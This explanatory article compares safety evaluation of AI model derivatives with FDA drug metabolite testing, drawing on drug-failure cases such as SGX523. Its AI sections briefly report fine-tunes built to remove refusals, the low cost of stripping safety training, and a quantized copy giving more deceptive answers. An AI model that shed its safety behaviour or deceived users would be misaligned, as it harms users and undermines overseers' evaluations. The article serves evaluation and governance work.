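# Safety testing of model derivatives, compared with drug metabolite testing

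## What model derivatives and drug metabolites are

A model derivative is an AI model made from another model, called the parent. The parent's developer trained it, evaluated it for safety and released its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A drug metabolite is a compound that the body makes from a drug. Toxicologists mostly test the drug, so they need to know when those tests are enough for the metabolites too. Similarly, AI developers need to know what they can conclude from evaluating the parent about the altered copies that people run.

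*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drafts a safety form for developers to publish alongside a model whose weights anyone can download. The form's disclaimer limits the listed safety properties to "this specific release and checkpoint", and the form asks for a new evaluation after merging, distillation or retraining. But as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, no mechanism exists for evaluating derivatives before people use them.

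The strict answer is also hard to apply because a model can have so many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One fairly ordinary parent, IBM's granite-3.1, had 146 derivatives across five generations. Nobody is going to run a full safety evaluation on each of them, and for some it would probably be a waste of effort. Evaluators therefore have to pick out the derivatives that need their own tests, starting with how people make them.

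### Four ways to make a derivative

**Quantization** means storing a model's weights with fewer bits each, so that the model can run on smaller machines. For example, a 4-bit format can represent sixteen different values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To convert the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04, the conversion program picks a scale, here 0.1, divides each weight by it and rounds, which gives 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying back by the scale gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0, so the second and third weights change slightly and the fourth becomes zero.

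Llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, quantizes weights in blocks of 32 that share one scale (Kurt, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, 2026). Each extra bit cuts the expected squared error to roughly a quarter. Other methods distribute precision unevenly. AWQ, one of those in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), protects the small share of weights that matter most to the output. Volunteers develop many of the llama.cpp formats, and third parties convert and upload the copies. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that a developer can also train a model with a particular format in mind, but people can quantize a model without this. Kurt shrank an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 15,317 to 4,685 mebibytes in 42 seconds on a 96-core server. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.50 to 62.43. That is a good tradeoff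 for the user, though none of Kurt's benchmarks measured whether the smaller copy still refused harmful requests.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on new data. The full version updates every weight. A common and much cheaper version, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. For one weight matrix W₀, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the formula as

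W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α controls the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, so the person doing the fine-tuning trains 1 number for every 256 in the original. This saves memory and computing time, which puts the method within reach of hobbyists as well as companies.

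People fine-tune models for many reasons. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face. The derivatives it studied more closely included models for writing code and for cybersecurity, and some whose makers aimed to remove refusals. According to *MAIAM*, removing safety training takes only a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

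**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest method is a weighted average, θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' lists of weights and λ is the first model's share. Suppose the first model has the four weights from above (0.70, −0.31, 0.12, −0.04) and the second has 0.50, −0.11, 0.32 and 0.16. If λ is 0.75, the merged model's weights are 0.65, −0.26, 0.17 and 0.01. The two lists have to match position by position, so people usually merge fine-tunes of the same parent.

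*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) recounts how averaging of this kind became popular with "model soups" in 2022. Task arithmetic followed a year later, and it subtracts the parent's weights from each fine-tune and adds the differences back to the parent. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) presents merging as a way to combine specialised skills with minimal resources, since it only requires arithmetic on existing files. Laufer and colleagues nevertheless found merges to be much rarer than the other kinds of derivative they tracked. Merges also pose a distinct problem, because each has at least two parents, which may have had different safety evaluations or none.

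**Distillation** trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In the plain form, the student learns to reproduce a large set of the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the form in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's assessment of them. Neither form copies weights from teacher to student. Companies use distillation to give a small model some of a large model's ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the output of its own much larger R1. Those students started with Qwen's weights and learned from R1's answers, so an evaluation of Qwen or R1 alone describes them only in part. Distillation takes more computation than rounding or averaging because it requires running the teacher and training the student.

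Distillation is also the hardest of the four to trace. Laufer and colleagues used the tags that uploaders attach to their models to trace fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges, but they did not map distillation. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage" problem, in which a developer who builds on a distilled model cannot tell where its refusal behavior came from.

Developers can also apply these methods one after another. Granite-3.1 had eighteen direct derivatives, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own, and the other 128 models in the family descend from those two. A quantized copy of a fine-tune of a fine-tune is several steps away from anything IBM tested.

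### What a safety evaluation measures

Safety evaluations cover a model's dangerous capabilities, such as whether it can give working help with a pathogen or break into a computer network. They also cover its safety behaviour, meaning what it will or won't do when asked. The usual measure of safety behaviour is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Evaluators also check for deception, among other things.

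Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make nearly the same distinction between capabilities and propensities, their word for systematic tendencies in behaviour. In their account, more capability always helps with a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Refusal fits this description, since a model that refuses too little will help a poisoner and one that refuses too much is no use to a chemistry student. They also hold that a serious risk requires both enough capability and the wrong propensity.

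A model's general quality and its safety only weakly predict each other. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which gave models the chance to use dangerous tools, the correlation between the two was only about 0.10. That figure compares models from different developers, so it is weak evidence about a parent and its derivatives. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) is more relevant because it compares a model with its own quantized copies. One 4-bit copy lost only one point on a test of following explicit instructions, so a user who checked only that it still worked would have noticed almost nothing, but its rate of deceptive answers rose by 11 points. A second 4-bit copy, made with AWQ, lost more than 5 points on the instruction test and complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than the original.

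A derivative can differ from its parent in its refusals but not its capabilities, or the reverse. A fine-tune that strips out refusals may leave the model's knowledge of chemistry as it was. The parent's refusal rate is then no guide to the derivative's, but its capability results may still hold, provided that the evaluators got past the refusals when they measured them, since a model that declines to answer looks much like one that doesn't know. A fine-tune on virology papers might add knowledge and leave the refusals in place. Even the parent's own results are not a firm baseline. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot rule out that a system has a given harmful capability.

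### Metabolites, animal tests and exposure

When someone swallows a drug, enzymes, mainly in the liver, start converting it into other compounds, called metabolites. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies, *Safety Testing of Drug Metabolites* (2020), distinguishes two phases. Phase 1 reactions, such as oxidation, alter the molecule itself, and their products are more likely than those of Phase 2 to be chemically reactive or to act on the body. Phase 2 reactions attach another chemical group, which generally makes the compound inactive and easier to dissolve in water. A metabolite may therefore be toxic even if the drug is harmless, or the reverse.

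Before large trials in people, companies give the drug to animals and look for damage. They track how much of it reaches the blood, and mostly they measure the parent drug. Not testing every metabolite separately is sensible because the animals' livers also make metabolites during the study, and if one is harmful, the harm should show. *Metabolites in the regulatory risk assessment of pesticides in the EU* describes this as a commonly held opinion but explains that it can fail because a test species may lack the enzyme that makes a particular metabolite, or have a different version of it. The FDA considers metabolites that occur only in humans to be rare. More often, the animals make the same metabolite but in smaller amounts than people do. Both kinds are called disproportionate metabolites.

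To measure exposure to a compound, toxicologists take blood samples over time, plot the compound's concentration against time and calculate the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC depends on both how much of the compound is in the blood and how long it stays there. A compound that stays at 100 nanograms per millilitre for ten hours has an AUC of 1,000 nanogram-hours per millilitre, and so does one that stays at 50 for twenty hours.

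The FDA's guidance gives exposure figures for an unnamed drug and one of its metabolites, M4. In people on the maximum recommended dose, total exposure to the drug and everything made from it was 10,220 units. The drug itself accounted for 1,800 and M4 for 7,700, about three quarters of the total. M4 exposure was 5,000 in monkeys on their highest dose, but in rats it was only 135 out of a total of 15,135. A rat study of this drug therefore barely tested M4, even though the rats received far more of the drug than any patient would. This mattered because M4 damaged genetic material in laboratory tests that the parent drug had passed.

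### Setting the two side by side

The parts of the two problems match up roughly as follows.

| Toxicology | AI models |
|---|---|
| Drug | Parent model |
| Metabolite | Derivative |
| Exposure: area under the blood concentration curve | Exposure: how much people use the model |
| Animal species in which the drug was tested | Version of the model that the developer evaluated |

Toxicology has a working rule for deciding which metabolites need separate tests, a problem that AI developers have barely started on for model derivatives. Regulators look first at metabolites above a set share of total exposure (10 percent in the FDA's guidance). They then check whether the animal studies already provide coverage, meaning that the tests on the parent drug are enough to judge the metabolite by. A similar rule for models would single out the widely used derivatives that the parent's evaluation doesn't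 cover.

Whether such a rule would work has not been tested, and the last row of the table is the weakest. A rat given a drug produces metabolites on its own, so a study of the drug partly tests them too. Evaluating a parent model does not produce derivatives, so someone has to make a 4-bit copy or a fine-tune and test it before the developer can know how it behaves.

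## Drugs whose metabolites harmed patients

An animal study tests a metabolite only if the animals make enough of it. SGX523, a cancer drug from SGX Pharmaceuticals, passed toxicology studies in rats and dogs but caused kidney failure in its first human trials. Neither species had made much of the metabolites that harmed patients. Chemists later worked out most of what had gone wrong, and a second company had the same problem with a similar drug.

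### Kidney failure in the SGX523 trials

SGX523 blocks MET, a receptor on the surface of cells that helps some tumours grow and spread. In January 2008 the company began two trials in patients with solid tumours, planning to enrol 36 people in each. In one trial, patients took the drug twice a day without a break, starting at 20 mg per dose. In the other, they started at 60 mg twice a day for two weeks, followed by a week off. Trials like these raise the dose in steps, from one small group of patients to the next, to find the highest dose people can tolerate.

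The company treated only ten patients, eight on the continuous schedule and two on the interrupted one. All six who took 80 mg a day or more developed kidney failure. Their blood levels of creatinine and urea nitrogen, two waste products that healthy kidneys remove, rose early. The interrupted trial had started at 120 mg a day, so even its first dose was too high.

SGX Pharmaceuticals (2008) announced on 27 March that the toxicity had appeared earlier than expected and was of a kind the preclinical work had given no reason to expect. By then, according to Fierce Biotech's *SGX shares slide on report of early-stage toxicity*, the company had stopped dosing in the interrupted trial but was still treating patients at a low dose in the other. It gave up on the drug later that year.

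The researchers analysed how the patients had processed SGX523 and found two insoluble metabolites at levels they had not seen in the rats or dogs. They then gave the drug to two male cynomolgus monkeys and examined the kidneys on day 18. They found crystals in the tubules, the fine channels in which urine forms, and inside giant cells, which form when immune cells fuse around something they can't digest. Although the study used only two monkeys, it reproduced the kidney damage seen in the patients, which the full rat and dog studies had not. The presence of the same crystals in the patients' kidneys is inferred from the monkey results.

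### An enzyme that dogs lack

The enzyme responsible is aldehyde oxidase, which adds an oxygen atom to certain ring-shaped parts of molecules, including the quinoline ring in SGX523. Chemists who independently investigated the failure mixed the drug with liver extracts from four species. Human and monkey extracts turned the drug into a compound labelled M11, rat extract made less M11, and dog extract made none. Experiments with enzyme inhibitors pointed to aldehyde oxidase and ruled out its close relative xanthine oxidase. The added oxygen also came from water, not air, as expected with aldehyde oxidase.

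M11 is SGX523 with one added oxygen atom, which makes it much less soluble. In the urine of monkeys that had swallowed SGX523, the chemists found about 70 times as much M11 as unchanged drug, although urine can dissolve only 3 percent as much M11. Relative to its solubility in urine, M11 was therefore more than 2,000 times as concentrated as the drug (70 divided by 0.03). The kidney also reabsorbs water from the urine as it flows through the tubules, which concentrates the M11. The excess M11 crystallizes and blocks the tubules.

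*Liver Humanized Chimeric PXB Mouse as a Model to Predict Human Renal Toxicity* (Johnson, Hutzler and colleagues) lists liver aldehyde oxidase as high in humans and monkeys, low in rats and mice, and absent in dogs. Rats and dogs were close to the worst pair the company could have picked to test this drug.

Johnson and colleagues, at the contract laboratory Inotiv, also tested the drug in mice whose livers consisted mostly of human cells. Eight of these mice and eight with ordinary livers received 100 mg per kilogram of body weight every day for a week. The ordinary mice kept their weight and all survived. The humanised mice lost about a fifth of their weight, two died on the last day of dosing, and their kidneys had dilated tubules containing crystals. Their kidney tissue contained 54,000 nanograms of M11 per gram, while the ordinary mice had too little to measure. The comparison is imperfect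 because the humanised mice also had about twice the blood exposure to SGX523 itself. But Uehara, Yasuda and colleagues, in *SGX523 causes renal toxicity through aldehyde oxidase-mediated less-soluble metabolite formation*, found similar kidney damage in a separate experiment. They also showed that two known blockers of aldehyde oxidase, raloxifene and hydralazine, inhibited M11 production in extracts from the humanised livers.

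### JNJ-38877605 and the rabbits

Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, had its own MET blocker with a quinoline ring, JNJ-38877605. Lolkema, Bohets and colleagues (2015), in *The c-Met tyrosine kinase inhibitor JNJ-38877605 causes renal toxicity*, describe its first human trial, which began with five patients on 60 mg once a day. Creatinine rose in all five, in four of them within two or three days. The rise was mild, caused no symptoms and went away after they stopped taking the drug. One patient restarted the drug after a three-day break, and creatinine rose again.

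The researchers then tried lower doses. They found no sign of kidney trouble at 10 and 20 mg, but at 40 mg creatinine rose in two of three patients. They directly measured how fast the kidneys filtered blood in one patient on 40 mg, and the rate had fallen from 98 to 45 millilitres a minute. The mild creatinine readings may therefore have understated the damage. Even 60 mg a day produced blood levels below those that had worked against tumours in animals, so no dose looked both safe and useful.

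Janssen had checked for species differences beforehand. Its scientists incubated the drug with liver cells from humans and from the candidate test animals, and compared the metabolites. Rat and dog cells made every metabolite that human cells made except a glucuronide (a compound with a sugar-like group attached), which the scientists considered non-toxic. On that basis they chose rats and dogs, and neither species developed kidney damage.

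After the trial they went back to the exception, a metabolite they called M10. Of the animals whose cells they had compared, only the rabbit made it, so they gave the drug to groups of four male rabbits for a month, at 100 to 350 mg per kilogram a week. The kidneys showed degeneration and inflammation, with needle-shaped crystals that were still present a month after dosing stopped. The rabbit was the right animal to test, but the team had chosen it because it made M10, and their analysis showed that the crystals consisted of other metabolites. Aldehyde oxidase produces these metabolites, which had turned up in every species' liver cells.

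The species differed in how much metabolite they had relative to the drug. In the blood of people taking 60 mg of JNJ-38877605, the most abundant metabolite measured 387 nanogram-equivalents per millilitre and the unchanged drug 111. The figures were 136 and 1,466 in rats, and 55 and 575 in dogs. People therefore had more than three times as much of their main metabolite as of the drug, while rats and dogs had about a tenth as much. The rat and dog studies mostly tested the drug itself, rather than the metabolites that people in the trial were largely exposed to.

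Lolkema and colleagues argue that blocking MET does not itself harm the kidneys, because several other MET blockers, two of them antibodies, have not caused this damage in patients. They never confirmed the crystals in a patient, having decided against kidney biopsies because the patients had only a mild rise in creatinine and no symptoms. In rabbits, they tried spacing out the doses and adding probenecid, which they hoped would stop the kidney from taking up the metabolites. Neither protected the animals, and Janssen ended development of the drug.

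### What a comparison of livers could have shown

Shah, Siramshetty and colleagues (2020) explain in *Predicting liver cytosol stability of small molecules* that SGX Pharmaceuticals chose rats and dogs as test species because liver microsomes from rats, dogs, monkeys and humans had all cleared the drug similarly. Microsomes are fragments of the cell's internal membranes, which laboratories separate from ground-up liver in a centrifuge. They carry the cytochrome P450 enzymes, which process many drugs. The company's comparison omitted aldehyde oxidase, the enzyme that produced the harmful metabolite, because it is in the cytosol, the fluid that the procedure leaves behind.

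Janssen's later experiments give an idea of how much a test using only microsomes can miss. A human liver extract that still contained the cytosol made about twenty times as much M3, one of the metabolites in the crystals, as microsomes did. The dog liver extracts that made no M11 also contained both microsomes and cytosol, a mixture called S9. If the company had run the same comparison with S9 before the trials, it would very likely have seen that dogs were unsuitable for this drug and that monkeys were a better choice.

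The work would have been minor compared with an animal study. Shah and colleagues used a robotic system to test 1,450 compounds in human and mouse cytosol, incubating each for an hour. Their results also suggest that this kind of mismatch is common. Of the 1,230 compounds they analyzed, human cytosol broke down 313 quickly (half was gone within 30 minutes). Mouse cytosol broke down only 128 that quickly, including 92 of the 313. One reference compound, carbazeran, had a half-life of three and a half minutes in human cytosol and more than two hours in mouse cytosol. Most of the compounds came from three research projects, so the proportions may not hold for drugs in general.

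Aldehyde oxidase can also make a drug fail by removing it too fast. Shah and colleagues describe a compound called FK3453, whose developers had estimated human exposure from microsomes, rats and dogs. In people, the enzyme left so little of the drug in the blood that the developers had to end the trials.

A better extract would probably have caught the problem with SGX523, but the problem with JNJ-38877605 was harder to catch. Janssen had used whole liver cells, which contain both sets of enzymes, and the harmful metabolites appeared in the cells of every species. The scientists had mainly checked whether each metabolite was present. Comparing the amounts might have made them more cautious, though perhaps only slightly. Lolkema and colleagues suspect that the kidney, which has its own aldehyde oxidase, makes some of the harmful compounds itself, and no test on liver cells would detect that.

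Checking a 4-bit copy of a model only with general-knowledge questions is the equivalent of the SGX523 mistake, because those questions never call for a refusal. A quick comparison is informative only if it tests the behavior that might have changed.

### Harmful metabolites known before SGX523

SGX523 did not prompt the US rule on metabolites, although the case would illustrate the rule well. The FDA announced a draft in June 2005, in *Draft Guidance for Industry on Safety Testing of Drug Metabolites; Availability* (2005). It issued the final version on 14 February 2008, a few weeks after the SGX523 trials began and six weeks before the company's announcement.

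That final version doesn't name any drug that prompted it, but the FDA gives three anonymous examples. One involves M4, which rats barely made. In another, a metabolite reached up to 50 percent of the parent drug's exposure in people, but only 15 percent in dogs, 10 percent in mice and a trace in rats. The drug had caused no significant toxicity in any of these animals, and the metabolite's structure gave no reason to expect any. When researchers gave the metabolite directly to dogs, it damaged the heart in every dog at every dose.

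Toxicologists already knew of medicines whose metabolites caused harm, such as the anaesthetic halothane. Fisher, Thummel and Kharasch describe how cytochrome P450 enzymes convert halothane into several products, including a reactive fragment that can bind to other molecules, and how its metabolites cause liver damage. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is the most familiar case. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a reactive compound and neutralises it with glutathione, a protective substance it stores. After an overdose, the glutathione runs out and the compound damages liver cells.

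With felbamate, an epilepsy drug, the cause is less certain. Cereghino (2003) reports in *What Ever Happened to Felbatol?* that about 3,300 patients had taken it before it went on sale in the United States in 1993, more than 900 of them for six months or longer. Reports of liver failure and aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, came after the launch. In *Felbamate Metabolism to Potentially Toxic Metabolite(s) by Human Liver Tissue In Vitro*, Hartman, Kapetanovic and colleagues described how the liver could turn felbamate into a reactive and possibly toxic compound. But Kapetanovic, Torchin and colleagues wrote in *Potentially reactive cyclic carbamate metabolite of the antiepileptic drug felbamate* (1998) that nobody knew whether the drug or a metabolite caused the harm. Such reactions are hard to study because they are rare. A reaction that affects one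 patient in 5,000 has about an even chance of not appearing at all among 3,300.

Halothane and paracetamol harm patients through metabolites that react almost as soon as they form. The FDA acknowledges that such metabolites are hard to detect and measure, though they can leave stable products behind. A rule based on blood levels works better for metabolites like M11, which last long enough to reach the blood and then the kidney.

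A metabolite can also do harm by interfering with the clearance of another drug. The liver converts gemfibrozil, a drug for high blood fats, into a glucuronide, a type of product that is usually inactive and easy to excrete. This glucuronide blocks an enzyme, CYP2C8, and a transport protein, OATP1B1, that the body needs to clear the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, so cerivastatin built up in the blood of people who took both medicines. High levels of cerivastatin can destroy muscle, and the products of muscle breakdown can shut down the kidneys. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in 2001 after a number of deaths, some of them in patients also taking gemfibrozil. Testing the glucuronide alone in animals would not have revealed this danger, because it arises only when cerivastatin is present.

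### Whether the US guidance would have caught SGX523

The guidance might not have applied to SGX523. The FDA's 2008 text excludes "some cancer therapies where a risk-benefit assessment is considered", on which the agency was preparing separate advice. A footnote in the FDA's 2020 revision refers developers of cancer drugs to ICH S9, an international guideline from 2010. The exemption makes some sense, since a person with advanced cancer may reasonably accept risks that would be unacceptable in a blood pressure pill. SGX523 was for patients with solid tumours, so it probably fell under the exemption, although the word "some" makes this uncertain. The company had in any case chosen its test animals before the final text came out, and the guidance is not binding.

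Even if SGX Pharmaceuticals had followed the FDA's guidance, it could still have chosen rats and dogs. The FDA advises companies to compare species in the laboratory before any human trial, and suggests using liver microsomes, liver slices or whole liver cells. The company had used microsomes. The FDA also wants toxicity studies of a worrying metabolite to be complete before large-scale trials begin, but SGX523 failed within its first ten patients.

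Blood levels might have misled the company as well. The FDA's 10 percent threshold refers to exposure in the blood. In Johnson and colleagues' humanised mice, blood exposure to M11 was only about 4 to 10 percent of the exposure to SGX523, depending on the dose, though their method probably understated it. But the kidneys of mice on the highest dose contained about 35 times as much M11 as SGX523. The FDA warns in a footnote that a metabolite making up more than 10 percent of what the body excretes in urine may point to damage confined to the kidney. It leaves companies to discuss such cases with its reviewers individually.

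## The 10 percent rule for testing drug metabolites

The 10 percent threshold in the FDA's guidance only identifies the metabolites that need a closer look. In practice, whether a company has to do anything more usually depends on how metabolite levels in patients compare with those in test animals, although most of the argument has been about the percentage.

### Ten percent of what?

In 2002, Baillie and nine colleagues from several large drug companies made the first proposal, which set a higher threshold. They suggested looking at metabolites that make up more than 25 percent of the drug-related material in human blood, and said test animals should be exposed to at least as much of those metabolites as people are.

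They chose 25 percent partly because laboratories could measure it. To measure how much of each metabolite people make, researchers give volunteers a single dose in which some of the molecules contain a radioactive carbon atom. They then separate the compounds in a blood sample and count the radioactivity in each. Every metabolite that keeps the radioactive atom gives the same signal per molecule, so the counts give each compound's share of the total even if nobody knows its structure. In the early 2000s this method worked well for compounds above 10 percent of the total, fairly well down to 5 percent, and poorly below that.

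The FDA set a lower threshold in its draft guidance, 10 percent of drug-related material, as FDAnews reported in *FDA Releases Guidance on Safety Testing for Drug Metabolites*. The agency warned that some metabolites below 10 percent might need tests too. In the final version of 2008, the FDA kept the number but measured it against exposure to the parent drug alone. A year later the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan agree on common guidelines, chose 10 percent of total drug-related exposure in its guideline M3(R2). The FDA adopted that threshold, which is roughly the same as the one in its own draft, in 2016 and kept it in 2020.

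The difference is large for a drug that the body converts almost completely, such as the one that produces M4. With patients' total exposure at 10,220 units, including 1,800 from the drug itself, the successive thresholds would have been as follows.

| Source of the threshold | Definition | Threshold for this drug (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry proposal, 2002 | 25 percent of total | 2,555 |
| FDA draft, 2005 | 10 percent of total | 1,022 |
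| FDA guidance, 2008 | 10 percent of parent drug | 180 |
| ICH guideline, 2009, and FDA guidance since 2016 | 10 percent of total | 1,022 |

Suppose this drug had another metabolite at 500 units. That is 28 percent of the exposure to the parent drug, far above the 2008 threshold, but only 5 percent of the total, which is below the present threshold. The drug and M4 together leave 720 units for all the other metabolites, so only M4 can exceed the present threshold. Up to three others could have exceeded the 2008 threshold.

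One company ran into this problem with vabicaserin, an experimental drug for schizophrenia. People's exposure to its main metabolite was up to 29 times their exposure to the drug itself. At that ratio, a metabolite with 10 percent of the parent drug's exposure makes up at most a third of 1 percent of the total. At least five minor metabolites might have crossed the 2008 threshold, and several would have been hard to make or measure. The company proposed comparing them with the main metabolite instead of the parent drug, and the FDA agreed. Anyone who wants a similar threshold for AI models will also have to choose what to measure the percentage against.

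The FDA's stated reason for the 10 percent threshold is consistency with other guidance, namely its own guidance on identifying drug residues in animals that people eat and a 1998 Environmental Protection Agency test guideline on metabolism. Neither version of the FDA's guidance derives the threshold from evidence about which metabolites have harmed people, so its basis is rather weak. *Metabolites in the regulatory risk assessment of pesticides in the EU* cautions that the quantity of a metabolite does not necessarily imply toxicity, which is a limitation of any percentage threshold. The 10 percent threshold does give companies a definite point at which to start looking.

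### The FDA's decision tree

The company first works out how much of people's total exposure comes from the disproportionate metabolite. It normally does this at steady state, when repeated doses have brought blood levels to a plateau. If the share is below 10 percent, the company doesn't have to test the metabolite further.

If a metabolite exceeds the 10 percent threshold, the company checks whether any of the test species forms it. If none does, the metabolite needs its own tests. Otherwise, the company compares exposure to the metabolite in the animals with exposure in people. The studies of the parent drug already cover the metabolite if the animals' exposure approaches that of people. If it doesn't, the company has to test the metabolite separately.

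The tree doesn't specify how close animal exposure must be to human exposure. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA describes adequate exposure as roughly equal to human exposure or greater. The FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2013), a set of questions and answers agreed among the ICH regulators, gives a more lenient rule of thumb. The regulators generally regard a twofold difference in exposure as meaningful, so animal exposure of at least half the human level is usually enough. If a metabolite makes up most of what people are exposed to, however, the regulators want animal exposure to it to be higher than human exposure.

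These comparisons use actual exposures, and toxicologists give animals very large doses, so a rat may convert only a small share of the drug into the metabolite and still have more of it in its blood than a patient does. Regulators normally compare people on the therapeutic dose with animals on the highest dose the animals can tolerate, since any damage at that dose reflects both the drug and its metabolites. If doctors could not monitor patients for that kind of damage, or if the risk would be unacceptable, they use the highest dose that did not cause it.

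Coverage also depends on the type of study. ICH regulators want adequate exposure in one species used to test general toxicity, one used to test effects on embryos and, if the drug needs a cancer study, one used for that. A metabolite that only dogs make in large amounts could therefore be covered for general toxicity but not for cancer, which companies study in rodents.

When a metabolite needs testing, the company can look for another species, among those that toxicologists routinely use, that makes enough of the metabolite, and give that species the parent drug. If it can't find one, it can synthesise the metabolite and give it to animals directly. The FDA acknowledges that direct dosing is difficult. The metabolite may be hard to make, the stomach may break it down, and the animal may convert it into further compounds that patients never encounter. The metabolite may also cause damage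 that the parent drug does not. Giving the parent drug to a species that makes the metabolite avoids most of these complications, but the company then has to separate the effects of the metabolite from those of the drug.

The tests on the metabolite resemble those on a new drug. The FDA recommends general toxicity studies at exposures at least comparable to those in people, and two laboratory tests for genetic damage. If the patients include women who could become pregnant, it also recommends a study of effects on embryos. If the cancer studies of the parent drug don't cover the metabolite, a separate cancer study is appropriate when people will take the drug continuously for at least six months or repeatedly for a chronic condition.

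Most Phase 2 metabolites need none of this testing, even when they are abundant. Acyl glucuronides are an exception because they can be chemically reactive. Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi (2017), in *A decade of drug metabolite safety testing*, add that a company should still justify not testing a simple glucuronide if only humans make it, if it is abundant, or if it stays in the body for a long time. Luffer-Atlas worked for the drug company Eli Lilly and Atrakchi for the FDA, so the article gives some idea of how industry and the regulator interpret the guidance. The FDA can also require fewer studies for drugs against serious diseases that lack a good treatment.

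### Three cases from the guidance

In Case 1 of the FDA's three examples, a metabolite made up 20 percent of the drug-related material in human blood, 5 percent in dogs and 1 to 2 percent in rats. Because its share was up to 20 times higher in people than in rats, the initial recommendation was to test the metabolite. But the toxicity studies had used doses so high that the rats and dogs had at least as much of the metabolite in their blood as patients on the maximum recommended dose. For example, if a patient's total exposure were 1,000 units, the metabolite would account for 200. A rat with a 2 percent share would reach 200 units at a total exposure of 10,000. The animals in the genetic damage, embryo and cancer studies had also been exposed to enough of the metabolite, so it needed no further tests.

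Case 2 is the drug with M4. The FDA doesn't name the drug, but it was R483, an experimental treatment for type 2 diabetes, and its developer investigated M4 before the guidance existed. M4 is well above the 10 percent threshold. Exposure to M4 was less than 2 percent of the human level in rats and 65 percent in monkeys. The monkey exposure would be enough under the usual rule of thumb, but because M4 made up most of what patients were exposed to, the monkeys should have had more of it than people did.

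Another reason for concern about M4 was that the parent drug had caused severe damage in monkeys, including in organs where nobody had expected it, but not in rats. M4 might explain the difference, since the monkeys had 37 times as much of it as the rats, but the FDA does not report whether it did.

The developer gave M4 directly to rats in a three-month toxicity study and a study of effects on embryos. In laboratory tests for genetic damage, M4 caused small mutations and larger changes to chromosomes, so the developer also ran a cancer study in rats. M4 had no activity at the drug's intended target, so a company that tested only for that activity would have had no reason to suspect it.

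The metabolite in Case 3 damaged dogs' hearts, although neither its structure nor the animal studies of the parent drug had indicated this risk. Like M4, it was inactive at the drug's intended target. It was chosen for testing because its level was high in people compared with animals. Dogs given the parent drug had made some of this metabolite, but apparently not enough to show the problem.

This is the guidance's best example of the rule catching something a chemist would have missed. It doesn't establish that patients were in danger, because the FDA gives no doses or blood levels for the dogs, and direct dosing can cause effects that the parent drug would not. The metabolite's level in people is also a little uncertain. In 2008 the FDA gave it as up to 50 percent of exposure to the parent, but the current version gives it as up to 50 percent of total exposure. They can't both be right,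 because a metabolite at half the level of the parent can make up at most a third of the total. The metabolite would very likely exceed 10 percent either way.

### What companies changed

Before 2008, companies usually tested radioactive drug in people late in phase 2 or in phase 3, the large trials before approval. Many now look for metabolites in blood samples from phase 1, the first small trials. They use high-resolution mass spectrometry, which detects compounds by their mass and can pick up minor metabolites. Animal studies with radioactive drug have become less common.

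In mass spectrometry, two compounds present in equal amounts can give very different signals, so analysts need a pure sample of a metabolite to convert its signal into an amount. At this stage they often don't have one. They can still compare species by mixing plasma from dosed people with drug-free animal plasma, and plasma from dosed animals with drug-free human plasma. This gives both samples the same background, so the ratio of their signals shows whether the animals had more or less of the metabolite than people did. The ratio doesn't give the metabolite's share of total exposure, so companies still need the radioactive study to apply the 10 percent threshold.

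The developers of GDC-0276, an experimental painkiller, used this method for two metabolites, M12 and M13. M12 made up more than half of the drug-related material in human blood, but exposure in rats and dogs was less than a thousandth of the human level. Rabbits made M12, so a rabbit study could cover effects on embryos, and the company also gave M12 directly to rats. M13 was borderline because exposure in dogs was 0.9 times that in people taking 270 mg twice a day. When the company cut the planned human dose to 90 mg for other reasons, the same dog data gave a ratio of 2.6, which resolved the concern.

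Laboratory comparisons between species help companies choose test animals, but they predict poorly what will circulate in the blood. *Application of Deuterium in an M1 Positive Allosteric Modulator Back-Up Program* describes a recent case in which a metabolite reached 18 to 21 percent of exposure in dogs, far more than incubations with liver cells had predicted, and 23 to 28 percent in rats. The researchers expected still higher levels in people.

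Separate animal studies of a metabolite are uncommon. According to Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi, at least one species in the original studies has usually had enough exposure to it. In a typical year, the FDA committee that reviews cancer studies sees at most one rodent study of a major human metabolite.

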